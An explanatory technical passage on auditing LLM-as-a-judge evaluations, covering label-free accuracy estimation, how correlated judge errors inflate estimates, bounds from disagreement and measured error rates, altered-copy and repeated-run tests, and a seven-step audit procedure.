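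When b is unknown, the covariances of pairs can rank the judges but cannot give their accuracies. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solved this by adding the covariance of three judges at a time. Dividing this three-way covariance by the covariance of judges 1 and 2 leaves −2b × J₃, which provides the missing equation. Once the share of correct answers, θ, is known, their formulas for the error rates are equivalent to:

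sensitivity = pass rate + J × (1 − θ)

specificity = fail rate + J × θ

If three judges like the one in the running example grade the same 10,000 answers and err independently, each pairwise covariance is 0.346 and the three-way covariance is −0.083. From these numbers, without human labels, the method recovers θ = 60%, a sensitivity of 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.9 and a specificity of 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.7.

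Estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement requires many answers. By Parisi and colleagues' formula, the standard error of each pairwise covariance is about 0.009 with 10,000 answers but 0.09 with 100, which is a quarter of the covariance.

### When judges share mistakes

Suppose two of the three judges are copies of one model that is right 80% of the time, and the third is an independent judge that is right 90% of the time. Half of the answers are correct. The copies always agree, so their covariance is 1, and each has a covariance of 0.48 with the third judge. The calculation now gives:

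each copy: J² = 1 × 0.48 ÷ 0.48 = 1, so its estimated accuracy is 100%

third judge: J² = 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 1 = 0.23, so its estimated accuracy is 74%

The method rates the worse model as perfect and the best judge as the weakest. The 74% is how often the third judge agrees with the copies, whose verdicts have in effect become the answer key. The EM algorithm gives the same wrong ratings, because the copies win every majority vote and the later rounds change nothing.

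The problem is milder when judges share only some of their mistakes. The next table applies Jaffe and colleagues' formulas to the running example, first with independent errors and then with an error correlation of 0.391. Kohli's estimate that nine judges provided about two effective votes is based on that correlation.

| | True value | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, correlation of 0.391 |
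|---|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy | 60% | 60% | 65.5% |
| Judges' sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Judges' specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, the method makes the judges look much more accurate than they are and removes only half a point of the 6-point error in the raw score of 66%. More answers would not help, because these estimates already assume unlimited data. The verdicts also show no sign of the problem, because three independent judges with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86, grading a system that is right 65.5% of the time, would produce exactly the same mix of verdicts.

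Parisi and colleagues considered one kind of dependence, a "cartel" of judges that follow some other target instead of the truth. A cartel changes the covariances in a recognizable way, and a small cartel distorts a vote weighted by the spectral estimates less than it distorts a majority vote. This result requires the judges outside the cartel to be independent of one another, which is doubtful for language models, since even models from different companies share many errors.

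Logical rules that relate categories to each other can also help estimate accuracy, as Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) showed in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. For example, if an item can belong to only one of two categories, a judge that assigns it to both must have made a mistake. The paper's estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. Such rules aren't available when each answer gets only a single pass-or-fail verdict.

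### Any true score can fit the verdicts

Without an assumption about how the judges' errors are related, their verdicts alone give no information about the share of answers that are correct. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. For any number of judges, each combination of verdicts could be as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones. If three judges unanimously pass 53% of the answers, for example, they could be passing 53% of the correct ones and 53% of the incorrect ones. The verdicts would then be unrelated to correctness, and any share of correct answers from 0% to 100% would fit them.

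Evaluators may be right that their judges are better than that, but they need evidence from outside the verdicts, such as earlier tests against human labels. Weak assumptions are not enough. For example, if we assume only that correct answers receive at least as many passes on average as incorrect ones, the two averages could still be equal, and then every score remains possible.

The same argument limits confidence intervals. Suppose a method always reports an interval and is guaranteed to include the true score at least 95% of the time, whatever the dependence between judges. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that, if the judges might be useless, the method must report the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. A method that reports a narrow interval from verdicts alone must therefore rely on a further assumption, usually independence.

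### Limits from measured error rates

Evaluators can narrow the range if they know from labelled data that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are at least some minimum. The limits that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive are:

highest possible accuracy = reported score ÷ minimum sensitivity

lowest possible accuracy = (reported score + minimum specificity − 1) ÷ minimum specificity

Suppose earlier tests show that the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a specificity of at least 0.65. It passes 66% of the answers. Since it passes at least 85% of the correct answers, at most 66 ÷ 0.85 = 77.6% of all answers are correct. It rejects 34% of the answers, including at least 65% of the incorrect ones, so at most 34 ÷ 0.65 = 52.3% are incorrect and at least 47.7% are correct. The true accuracy is therefore between about 48% and 78%.

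Calculating this range requires no assumption about how the judge's errors relate to those of other judges. The range is wide because it allows for extreme cases. The true accuracy could be 77.6% only if the judge rejected every incorrect answer, and 47.7% only if it passed every correct one. If the evaluators also knew that the sensitivity was at most 0.95 and the specificity at most 0.75, they could use the Rogan–Gladen formula to narrow the range to between 52% and 68%.

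Establishing the minimum rates also takes labels. If a judge's specificity is 0.7, evaluators need labels for more than 200 incorrect answers to show with 95% confidence that it is at least 0.65. In the running example, they would have to label over 500 random answers to find that many. If they can label answers from the current run, PPI++ gives a margin of about 5 points each way with only 200 labels. The limits are more useful when the labels come from older work and evaluators trust them to establish the judge's minimum rates, but not its exact error rates.

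Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried their method on 1,000 texts that experts had checked for toxicity, 65% of which were toxic. Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that a judge flags. The researchers calculated minimum rates for three older models so that all six minimums hold together with 95% confidence.

| Judge | Texts flagged | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Possible share of toxic texts |
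|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.755 | 0.823 | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.615 | 0.797 | 35.1% to 78.5% |
| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 0.300 | 0.813 | 10.5% to 90.6% |

The true share must fall within all three ranges, so it lies between 46.8% and 74.4%. Both limits come from GPT-4's range, which the two weaker judges do not narrow. Because the error rates and the verdicts came from the same 1,000 texts, the example shows how the method works more than how well it would do on new data.

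With only the number of votes for each text, and no record of which judge cast them, the possible range widens to between 30.8% and 78.8%, because GPT-4's votes then count the same as Claude 2's. The researchers had only vote counts for another 28,194 texts. Even using the measured error rates without a safety margin, they could conclude only that at least 55.4% of those texts were toxic. Evaluators should therefore save every judge's verdict separately.

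### Choosing better answers without labels

Label-free estimates of a judge's accuracy can be wrong and still help to combine the judges' scores. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on best-of-N selection, in which a model writes 50 or 100 answers to the same question, several judges score them, and the system returns the answer with the best combined score. The measure of success is how often the returned answer is right.

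FUSE starts from the spectral method and adds a label-free test for dependence. If the judges are independent, the three-way covariance of judges 1, 2 and 3 divided by the covariance of judges 1 and 2 equals −2b × J₃. This depends only on judge 3, so replacing judges 1 and 2 with any other pair should give the same ratio. The test measures how much the ratio varies between pairs. It needs at least four judges, because a panel of three has only one pair to go with each judge.

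If the ratios vary more than random noise can explain, this proves that the judges are dependent. Judges can also be dependent when the ratios vary little. For example, if four judges have the same error rates and every pair shares mistakes to the same degree, all the ratios are equal, however strong the dependence is.

FUSE uses the test to reduce dependence among the judges. Many of them give numerical scores, which it must turn into passes and fails. It chooses the pass marks that make the ratios vary least, then estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity. It uses these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, taking three judges at a time and averaging over all trios. Finally, it fits a weighted combination of the judges' original scores to these probabilities.

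The table compares FUSE with three other ways to select an answer and with random choice. WEAVER is an alternative method that uses human-verified answers for 5% of the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields. The olympiad problems are adapted from those proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Questions and answering model | Random choice | Average of judges | Dawid–Skene | FUSE | WEAVER |
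|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 60.1% | 54.3% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 37.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 47.1% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 75.2% | 55.1% | 83.9% | 74.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | not tested | 54.3% | 51.2% |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen3 30B | 53.3% | 63.8% | not tested | 63.8% | 62.1% |

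The first four rows come from ten tests covering five benchmarks and two answering models. FUSE beat the plain average of the judges in all ten tests and beat WEAVER in five. Without FUSE's adjustments, two older methods often did worse than the plain average. Dawid–Skene did worse in all ten tests, and Jaffe and colleagues' method did worse in seven. Lee, Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results of Jaffe and colleagues' method to correlated judges.

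On Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE beat random choice by about 14 questions out of 649. On the olympiad problems, the judges were about equally accurate and nearly independent, so a plain average was close to the best possible rule.

A clear advantage of working without labels is that the results can't be skewed by labels from unrepresentative questions. In another test, Lee, Ma and colleagues mixed questions from five benchmarks. With answers from the 8B model, FUSE beat WEAVER by 4.3 points when WEAVER's labels came from all five benchmarks, and by 6.8 points when they came only from GPQA.

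*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with nine small models, none larger than 3 billion parameters. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, instead of grading answers. The researchers used a simplified form of Dawid–Skene that gives each model a single reliability and assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. They sampled eight answers per question from each model, so that a model could split its vote between several answers.

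| Rule | Uses the answer key | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| Divided votes, equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To identify the model | 75.0% |
| Divided votes, reliabilities from the answer key | Yes | 76.2% |
| Divided votes, reliabilities from agreement | No | 76.9% |

Using the answer key gave no detectable advantage over using agreement among the models. Agreement did slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error once the analysis accounts for sampling variation in the fitted reliabilities. The gain over the best single model came mostly from 120 arithmetic word problems, on which that model was weak. On the two largest benchmarks, with 600 questions each, the difference from that model was at most 0.2 points.

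Multiple-choice questions also suit the method better than pass-or-fail verdicts, because two wrong models can still give different answers. Rozza and colleagues prove that with three or more possible answers, and if their other assumptions hold, the method does not need most of the models to beat chance.

### Good rankings, inflated accuracies

A rough idea of which judges deserve more weight is enough to choose an answer, but certifying that a system is right 60% of the time requires the judges' error rates. Estimates of those rates made without labels can be far off even when they rank the judges well.

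Rozza and colleagues tested two rival label-free methods on the multiple-choice questions. The methods ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracies. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 14 percentage points and the other by 10. Shared mistakes probably explain much of this. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 43% of the time, roughly 11 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. If all the judges share errors to a similar degree, their estimated accuracies all rise and their order stays the same. If only some of them do, as with the copied judge, the order can reverse.

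The probabilities attached to individual answers were inflated too. Rozza and colleagues' own method had an average confidence of 99.1% in its chosen answers, but only 76.9% of them were right. Using that confidence to estimate accuracy would have given a figure 22 points too high.

A solution can fit the data closely and still be wrong. When each model gave only one answer per question, the program could reach a solution that fitted the models' answers better than the one the researchers used, but was right on only about 9% of questions. This solution gave the strongest models very low reliabilities. The program reached it every time it started with every model's reliability set to 0.3, and never when it started from 0.6.

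Small panels were especially prone to such failures. In one version of the method, 58 of the 84 possible panels of three models collapsed to an average accuracy of 15.8%. Evaluators can detect most of these collapses without labels by comparing the method's choices with the most common answer. The two matched on 17% of questions in the failed panels, compared with 67% in the others. This check does not detect moderate overestimates.

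The toxicity data show how large the error can be with ordinary pass-or-fail judges. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer published how often each combination of verdicts occurred, so readers can apply Jaffe and colleagues' formulas to those frequencies and compare the results with the experts' labels.

| | Label-free estimate | Value from expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| J of GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| J of GPT-4 Turbo | 0.79 | 0.51 |
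| J of Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Share of toxic texts | 51% | 65% |

The estimates ranked the three judges correctly but overstated the accuracy of each, and they put the share of toxic texts 14 percentage points too low. GPT-4's uncorrected share of 56% was closer to the truth. If an expert had labelled 12 randomly chosen texts, the typical error would have been about as large as the label-free estimate's, and 50 labels would have halved it.

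## What can unlabelled items reveal without assuming that judges are independent?

Evaluators can prove that some verdicts on unlabelled items are wrong without assuming anything about how judges' errors are related, but estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement requires such an assumption. If an item has only one right answer, at least one of two contradictory verdicts on it must be wrong. Evaluators can look for contradictions between two judges, between one judge's verdicts on an answer and on an altered copy, and between repeated runs of the same judge.

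### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges disagree on a share d of the items. At most one of them is right about each of those items, while both may be right about all the others. This gives a limit:

highest possible mean accuracy = (1 − d) + d ÷ 2 = 1 − d ÷ 2

If two judges disagree on 50 of 100 items, their mean accuracy is at most 75%, so they cannot both be 80% accurate. One could still be perfect if the other is right on only half the items. In a larger panel, the number of judges who are right about an item cannot exceed the size of the largest group that agrees. For example, if five judges split three to two, at most 60% of their verdicts on that item are right.

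Two judges that always agree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so their agreement alone doesn't show how accurate they are. The table applies the limit to the running example, in which each of three judges grades 82% of 10,000 answers correctly.

| Relationship between the judges' errors | Average disagreement between two judges | Highest possible mean accuracy | True accuracy |
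|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.6% | 86.2% | 82% |
| Correlation of 0.391 | 16.8% | 91.6% | 82% |
| Identical | 0% | 100% | 82% |

The limit is valid in all three cases, but it becomes less informative as the judges share more mistakes.

The limit also applies only to the items the judges graded. If the 100 items are a random sample from a larger set, the disagreement rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points each way. The rate in the full set could be as low as 40%, which would raise the limit to 80%. The argument fails for items with more than one defensible label.

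### Searching for a possible answer key

Evaluators often want a judge to be reliable on correct and incorrect answers separately. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes a way to check such a requirement without labels. For every possible number of correct answers, the method checks whether each judge could meet the requirement if that number were true. If no number works for all the judges, at least one judge must fall short.

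Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers, and the evaluators require a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%. Judge A passes 66 answers and judge B passes 40.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers possible | 66 ÷ 0.8 = 82 | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 |
| Most incorrect answers possible | 34 ÷ 0.8 = 42 | 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 |
| Range for the number of correct answers | 58 to 82 | 25 to 50 |

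Judge A can meet the requirement only if at least 58 answers are correct, and judge B only if at most 50 are. These ranges do not overlap, so the alarm goes off. Apart from rounding, an alarm based on these totals goes off whenever two judges' pass rates differ by more than one minus the required rate. Here they differ by 26 points, so any requirement above 74% would trigger it.

Comparing judges' verdicts item by item can reveal errors that their totals hide. Two judges could each pass 60 of 100 answers and still disagree on 50 of them. At least one judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so they can't both be 80% accurate, because they would then make only 40 errors between them.

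Two later papers, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), extend the alarm to judges that choose between answer A, answer B and a tie. Both use an example with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's creators. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. A program can check all 351 possible splits of the 25 correct answers among the three labels. According to both papers, no split allows both graders to be right on more than half of the items with each label.

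This result is wrong. Suppose the true labels are 7 As, 13 Bs and 5 ties. The first grader could be right on 5 of the As, 10 of the Bs and all 5 ties, and the second on 4 of the As, all 13 Bs and 3 of the ties. The published item-by-item counts are compatible with this answer key. If the true labels are instead 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of the items with each label. The alarm should therefore trigger only if the requirement is stricter than two thirds.

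The corrected example shows how much the alarm can miss. According to the human experts' votes, one grader was right on only one of the four As, and the other was right on only one of the seven ties. Both graders failed the 50% requirement, but their totals are not enough to prove it.

The alarm, which Corrada-Emmanuel compares to a smoke alarm, cannot identify which judge is faulty. It may also go off because the items have no single right answer. Outside information makes it more sensitive. For example, if the evaluators knew that at most 55 of the 100 answers were correct, judge A's 66 passes alone would prove that judge A misses the 80% requirement.

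### Comparing an answer with an altered copy

Evaluators can also look for contradictions within a single judge's verdicts. They alter an answer in a way that has a known effect on the right verdict, then have the judge grade both versions. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It works even when nobody knows the right verdict on the original.

| Alteration | Expected result | Fault that the test can reveal |
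|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | The same answer wins | The judge favours a position |
| Paraphrase the answer | Same verdict | The judge reacts to wording |
| Add blank lines or spaces | Same verdict | The judge reacts to layout |
| Repeat sentences as padding | The score does not rise | The judge rewards length |
| Change numbers or cut off the ending | Lower score | The judge misses errors or gaps |
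| Reverse the answer's conclusion | Opposite verdict | The judge overlooks the content |

*BabelJudge* (2026) makes several of these changes with simple rules based on spaces, sentence endings and digits, so the same program works in many languages. It also shuffles sentences and removes names.

The limit for two judges also applies to one judge's verdicts on two versions of an item, if the difference between the versions should not affect the verdict. Suppose each pair of answers has one better answer, and swapping their order changes 30% of a judge's verdicts. The judge's accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is then at most 85%.

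Evaluators can learn more by planting errors. If they insert a serious factual error into an answer, the altered copy is wrong whether or not the original was right. If a judge passes 30 of 100 such copies, its specificity on planted errors is 70%, measured without anyone labelling an answer. Its specificity on the system's own errors may be lower, because a planted error can contradict the rest of the answer, which makes it easier to notice.

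### Four judges under RAND's tests

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a free program from RAND that generates altered copies and measures how judges respond. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o-mini wrote the altered copies, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them.

The table shows how often a judge gave the expected score, averaged over the four judges. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS mostly require yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer is harmful or unsafe.

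| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Different spacing between lines | 35% | 62% | 73% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 53% | 55% | 83% |
| Indented lines | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 48% | not reported | 73% |
| Reversed verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

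Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording. But on PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score for only 38% of identical copies, so low results on altered layouts do not show that the layout caused them. The evidence from HarmBench is stronger, because results there were 6 to 18 points lower with altered layouts than with identical copies. On FORTRESS, however, paraphrasing lowered results more than any change in layout.

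The samples were also very small, with only ten items in most tests. A judge that gives the expected score on five of ten items could have a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. In the PERSUADE figures, a score that is one point off counts as a complete failure. GPT-4o's average error on these essays ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 points across tests.

Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four judges, had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS, while Gemini was slightly ahead on PERSUADE.

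The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents' actions on harmful tasks. Here Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet, whose scores often contradicted its own written reasoning. The researchers edited 16 records to violate the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Opus detected 11 of the violations, and each of the other judges detected 14. Gemini accepted 12 of the records that satisfied the rubric, and each of the others accepted 15. Combining the three best judges gave an overall accuracy of 91%, the same as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

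### When the alteration needs a human check

An altered copy is a fair test only if the alteration does what the evaluators intended. A program can reliably swap two answers or add a blank line, but a language model may drop an important qualification when it paraphrases an answer. When asked to plant an error, it may write a sentence that is still true. People should therefore check alterations that depend on meaning, especially in long records. In the RAND study, reviewers accepted all the altered copies for the three simpler benchmarks. For AgentHarm, the reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that were meant to break the rubric, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with writing them.

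People also need to check whether the expected result fits the rubric. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. Layout doesn't affect whether a summary is accurate, but it can affect whether an email looks professional. Extra indentation can change what a Python program does.

In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) measured how often automatic tests go wrong. SANE uses an AI agent to design alterations for a particular rubric, while RAND's program applies a fixed list. The researchers ran both without human review on five qualities, including fluency and toxicity, and had GPT-5.2 check the results.

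| | SANE | RAND's program |
|---|---|---|
| Test designs that suited the rubric | 81% | 71% |
| Altered copies that made the intended change, among suitable designs | 71% | 86% |
| Tests that were valid overall | 57% | 61% |

About four in ten automatic tests were invalid with either program. Unless evaluators check the tests, they could easily blame the judge for a bad one. GPT-5.2 may also have made mistakes, and Ludwick and Hsiao say that human reviewers would give an independent estimate of its error rate.

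After GPT-5.2 removed the invalid tests, SANE's results were informative about accuracy. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges by how many tests of summary faithfulness they passed, then compared this ranking with one based on human labels from another benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for RAND's program. This suggests that well-designed alterations can help choose a judge, although the researchers could compare the rankings for only one quality. The pass rate on such tests still doesn't estimate a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers.

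### Running the same judge again

Repeated runs need no alterations. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate for a question is the share of runs in which the judge's verdict differs from its most common verdict on that question.

At a temperature of 1, the average flip rate was 13.6%. If each comparison has one right verdict, accuracy is highest when the most common verdict is the right one, so the judges' average accuracy over all runs cannot be above 86.4%. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. The table shows how many runs a majority vote needed to match the result of all 50.

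| Questions | Runs for a 90% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable questions | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable questions | 15 | More than 50 |

It is therefore more efficient to run the judge a few times on everything and save further runs for items where its verdict changes.

The study was a deliberately hard test, because both answers to each question were good. The judges gave them average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The study also changed the order of the answers at random between runs, so the flip rate combines chance with position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% without any randomness in its verdicts. Evaluators can separate the two causes by repeating the comparison in a fixed order before swapping the answers.

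Rewording the prompt had a similar effect. The study gave both judges a second prompt with the same meaning for ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. More runs with the original prompt could not have revealed these changes.

Recent models can also be inconsistent on complex tasks. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded 52 AI-written research papers four times. Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 57.7% for Opus. When the grades for a paper differ, at least one of the four must be wrong, so the average accuracy of the overall grades is at most 97% for Astra and 89% for Opus.

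Opus was nevertheless more consistent on the individual criteria. On the main rubric, it gave the same rating in all four runs 95% of the time, compared with 90% for Astra. A paper had to meet every relevant criterion to pass each stage, so a single changed rating could alter its grade. Opus's changes apparently fell more often on criteria that decided the grade. Evaluators should therefore measure the repeatability of the final grade as well as of the individual ratings.

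Astra's consistency is also partly uninformative. It never passed a paper on both of the first two stages, so its four runs agreed perfectly on that decision, as they would for any judge that fails every paper. Repeatable judges can also be badly biased. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 made the judges more repeatable but changed their average severity by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

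### The No-Data Algorithm

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (De Wynter, 2025) proposes a more ambitious test, the No-Data Algorithm. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing it. The judge has to show that it understands why an answer deserves its label.

The method needs a rubric made up of yes-or-no criteria, such as "the response must be in West Frisian" and "the response must not be cut off". It also needs a verifier, a program or language model that can check the criteria. For each answer, the test proceeds as follows:

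1. The judge labels the answer and produces a similar one that should get the same result on every criterion.
2. The verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. One checks whether parts of the new answer meet the same criteria as parts of the original, and the other checks whether the complete lists of results match.
3. If the judge fails, the test of that answer ends. If it passes, it produces another similar answer, until it has passed r rounds.

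The success rate is the share of answers on which the judge passes every round. The algorithm also reverses some labels on which the judge fails, but de Wynter treats the success rate as the main result.

De Wynter argues that a judge without the necessary knowledge can prepare for only one of the two challenges, and calculates that it will escape detection over r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, which is 1/64, or 1.6%, for three rounds. The proof appears to leave out the case where the verifier chooses the challenge the judge has prepared for, which happens half the time. Including it would raise the chance of passing three rounds to at least (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

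More fundamentally, neither challenge tests whether the label is correct. A judge can pass both by producing a close copy that gets the same result on every criterion, even if it combines those results into the wrong verdict. The experiments show how far the success rate can differ from accuracy. In the first, the judges labelled strings of zeros and ones using rules such as "has more than five ones". In the second, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian that native speakers had labelled. Each experiment also had a condition where the judge used the wrong rules.

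| Judge and task | Accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, strings, right rules | 62% | 100% |
| o3-mini, strings, right rules | 99.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian, right rules | 76% | 86% to 88% |
| Decision tree, strings, wrong rules | 54% | 5% |
| o3-mini, strings, wrong rules | 61% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian, wrong rules | 52% | 1% |

The success rate clearly separated judges with the right rules from judges with the wrong ones. It was also only about 35% for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which has no known proficiency in West Frisian, even with the right rubric. But a simple decision tree passed every challenge despite being only 62% accurate, while o3-mini passed 81% with nearly perfect accuracy. A low success rate is therefore a reason to investigate a judge, but a high one does not show that its labels are right.

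The West Frisian test also relied on labels in practice, since de Wynter first used labelled examples to find prompts that worked well. Without such examples, evaluators would have to trust the verifier. GPT-4.1 served as both judge and verifier, and a verifier based on the same model as the judge may misread a criterion in the same way.

The mathematical argument also assumes that the right label follows entirely from the rubric and a fixed rule for combining its criteria. De Wynter acknowledges that a poor rubric makes the result misleading. For example, if a rubric rewards citations even when they are irrelevant, a judge could pass every round by replacing one irrelevant citation with another.

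## How can the three kinds of check be combined in one audit?

No single kind of check catches every error, so an audit needs all three. The table compares them on the seven kinds of error from the first section. The last column covers altered copies and repeated runs as well as verdicts on ordinary unlabelled items.

| Kind of error | Panel of judges | Human spot-check | Unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
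| Random noise | Partly: voting reduces it but does not measure it | Partly: it adds to the error rate but looks the same as bias | Catches: repeated runs give different verdicts |
| One judge's bias | Partly: the judge stands out unless the others share its bias | Catches: the error rates show its size and direction | Partly: altered copies reveal only the biases that someone thought to test |
| Shared error | Misses: the judges agree on the wrong verdict | Catches: people also label answers on which the judges agree | Partly: planted errors can expose it, but agreement cannot |
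| A rubric that measures the wrong thing | Misses: all the judges apply the same rubric | Partly: reviewers may notice if they can comment on the rubric | Misses: a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently |
| Faulty human labels | Partly: a label that every judge contradicts deserves a second look | Partly: a second reviewer finds slips but not a shared misreading | Misses: there are no human labels to check |
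| Parsing faults | Partly: one judge's missing scores stand out, but a fault in shared code does not | Partly: labels expose misread grades unless these are rare | Partly: a program can count missing scores but not misread ones |
| Change after a judge is updated | Partly: the updated judge moves away from the others | Partly: old labels help only if the new version grades the same answers | Catches: verdicts on the same answers change |

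Shared errors are the main reason to pay for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified the rubrics for five judges without human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

A bad rubric is the hardest fault to find, because people and LLM judges may both apply it faithfully. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check the short messages Netflix uses to explain its recommendations. Reviewers found some messages confusing or oddly framed even though they met every required criterion. Such messages don't necessarily lower the measured agreement between the judge and the reviewers, so reviewers need a way to comment on the rubric as well as apply it.

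### The audit in seven steps

The cheap checks come first, so that an obviously faulty judge fails before anyone pays for human labels.

1. Write down the criteria, the decision that the score must support and the score that would change it. Stop if reviewers cannot apply the criteria consistently to a few trial answers.
2. Run the judge on altered copies and several times on identical answers. Stop if the contradictions rule out the accuracy that the decision requires. For example, if swapping two answers changes 30% of a judge's verdicts, the judge cannot be 90% accurate.
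3. Run a panel of judges from different developers on all the answers, and save every raw reply, verdict, parsing failure and judge version. Stop if the main judge often gives no readable score or gives nearly every answer the same one.
4. Draw a random sample of all the answers and a smaller targeted sample. Have reviewers label both without seeing any verdicts. Stop if the reviewers disagree too often for their labels to serve as a reference.
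5. Measure each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and how often the judges are wrong together. Stop if the main judge passes incorrect answers nearly as often as correct ones.
6. Correct the score and calculate its interval. Stop if the interval contains the score that would change the decision, and either label more answers or leave the decision open.
7. Set aside unlabelled items and grade them regularly. Stop using the corrected score for new results if the verdicts on these items shift.

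An experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows why the records in step 3 are needed. Pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When the weak Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were right 32 percentage points more often than the first-round verdicts. But the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not parse a first-round reply, and it did not save the replies, so nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from parsing failures.

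*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) gives an example of step 4. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing the verdicts. With each group weighted by its share of the 3,000 responses, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels 91.4% of the time. On the disputed responses, the human label matched DeepSeek's verdict about three times in five. An estimated 60% of DeepSeek's mistakes were therefore on responses where Claude had given the same verdict, and a review of the disputed responses alone would have missed them.

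Step 5 includes separate error rates because overall agreement can hide a useless judge. In one of the validation samples for *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the judge called every response faithful, which matched 102 of 105 human labels but missed all three inaccurate responses. Three examples are also far too few to estimate specificity, so the sample could not show whether the judge would ever catch an inaccuracy.

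### Keeping tuning and validation apart

Evaluators usually improve the judge's prompt by studying the judge's mistakes on labelled answers. They then need to validate the prompt on different answers, because it may fit the peculiarities of the ones they studied.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) measured this effect. The researchers tuned a prompt on 540 human-labelled items, using DeepSeek as the judge, and then tested it on 108 new items. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt, so the researchers chose it as their main judge. If they had looked only at the tuning items, they would have greatly overestimated DeepSeek.

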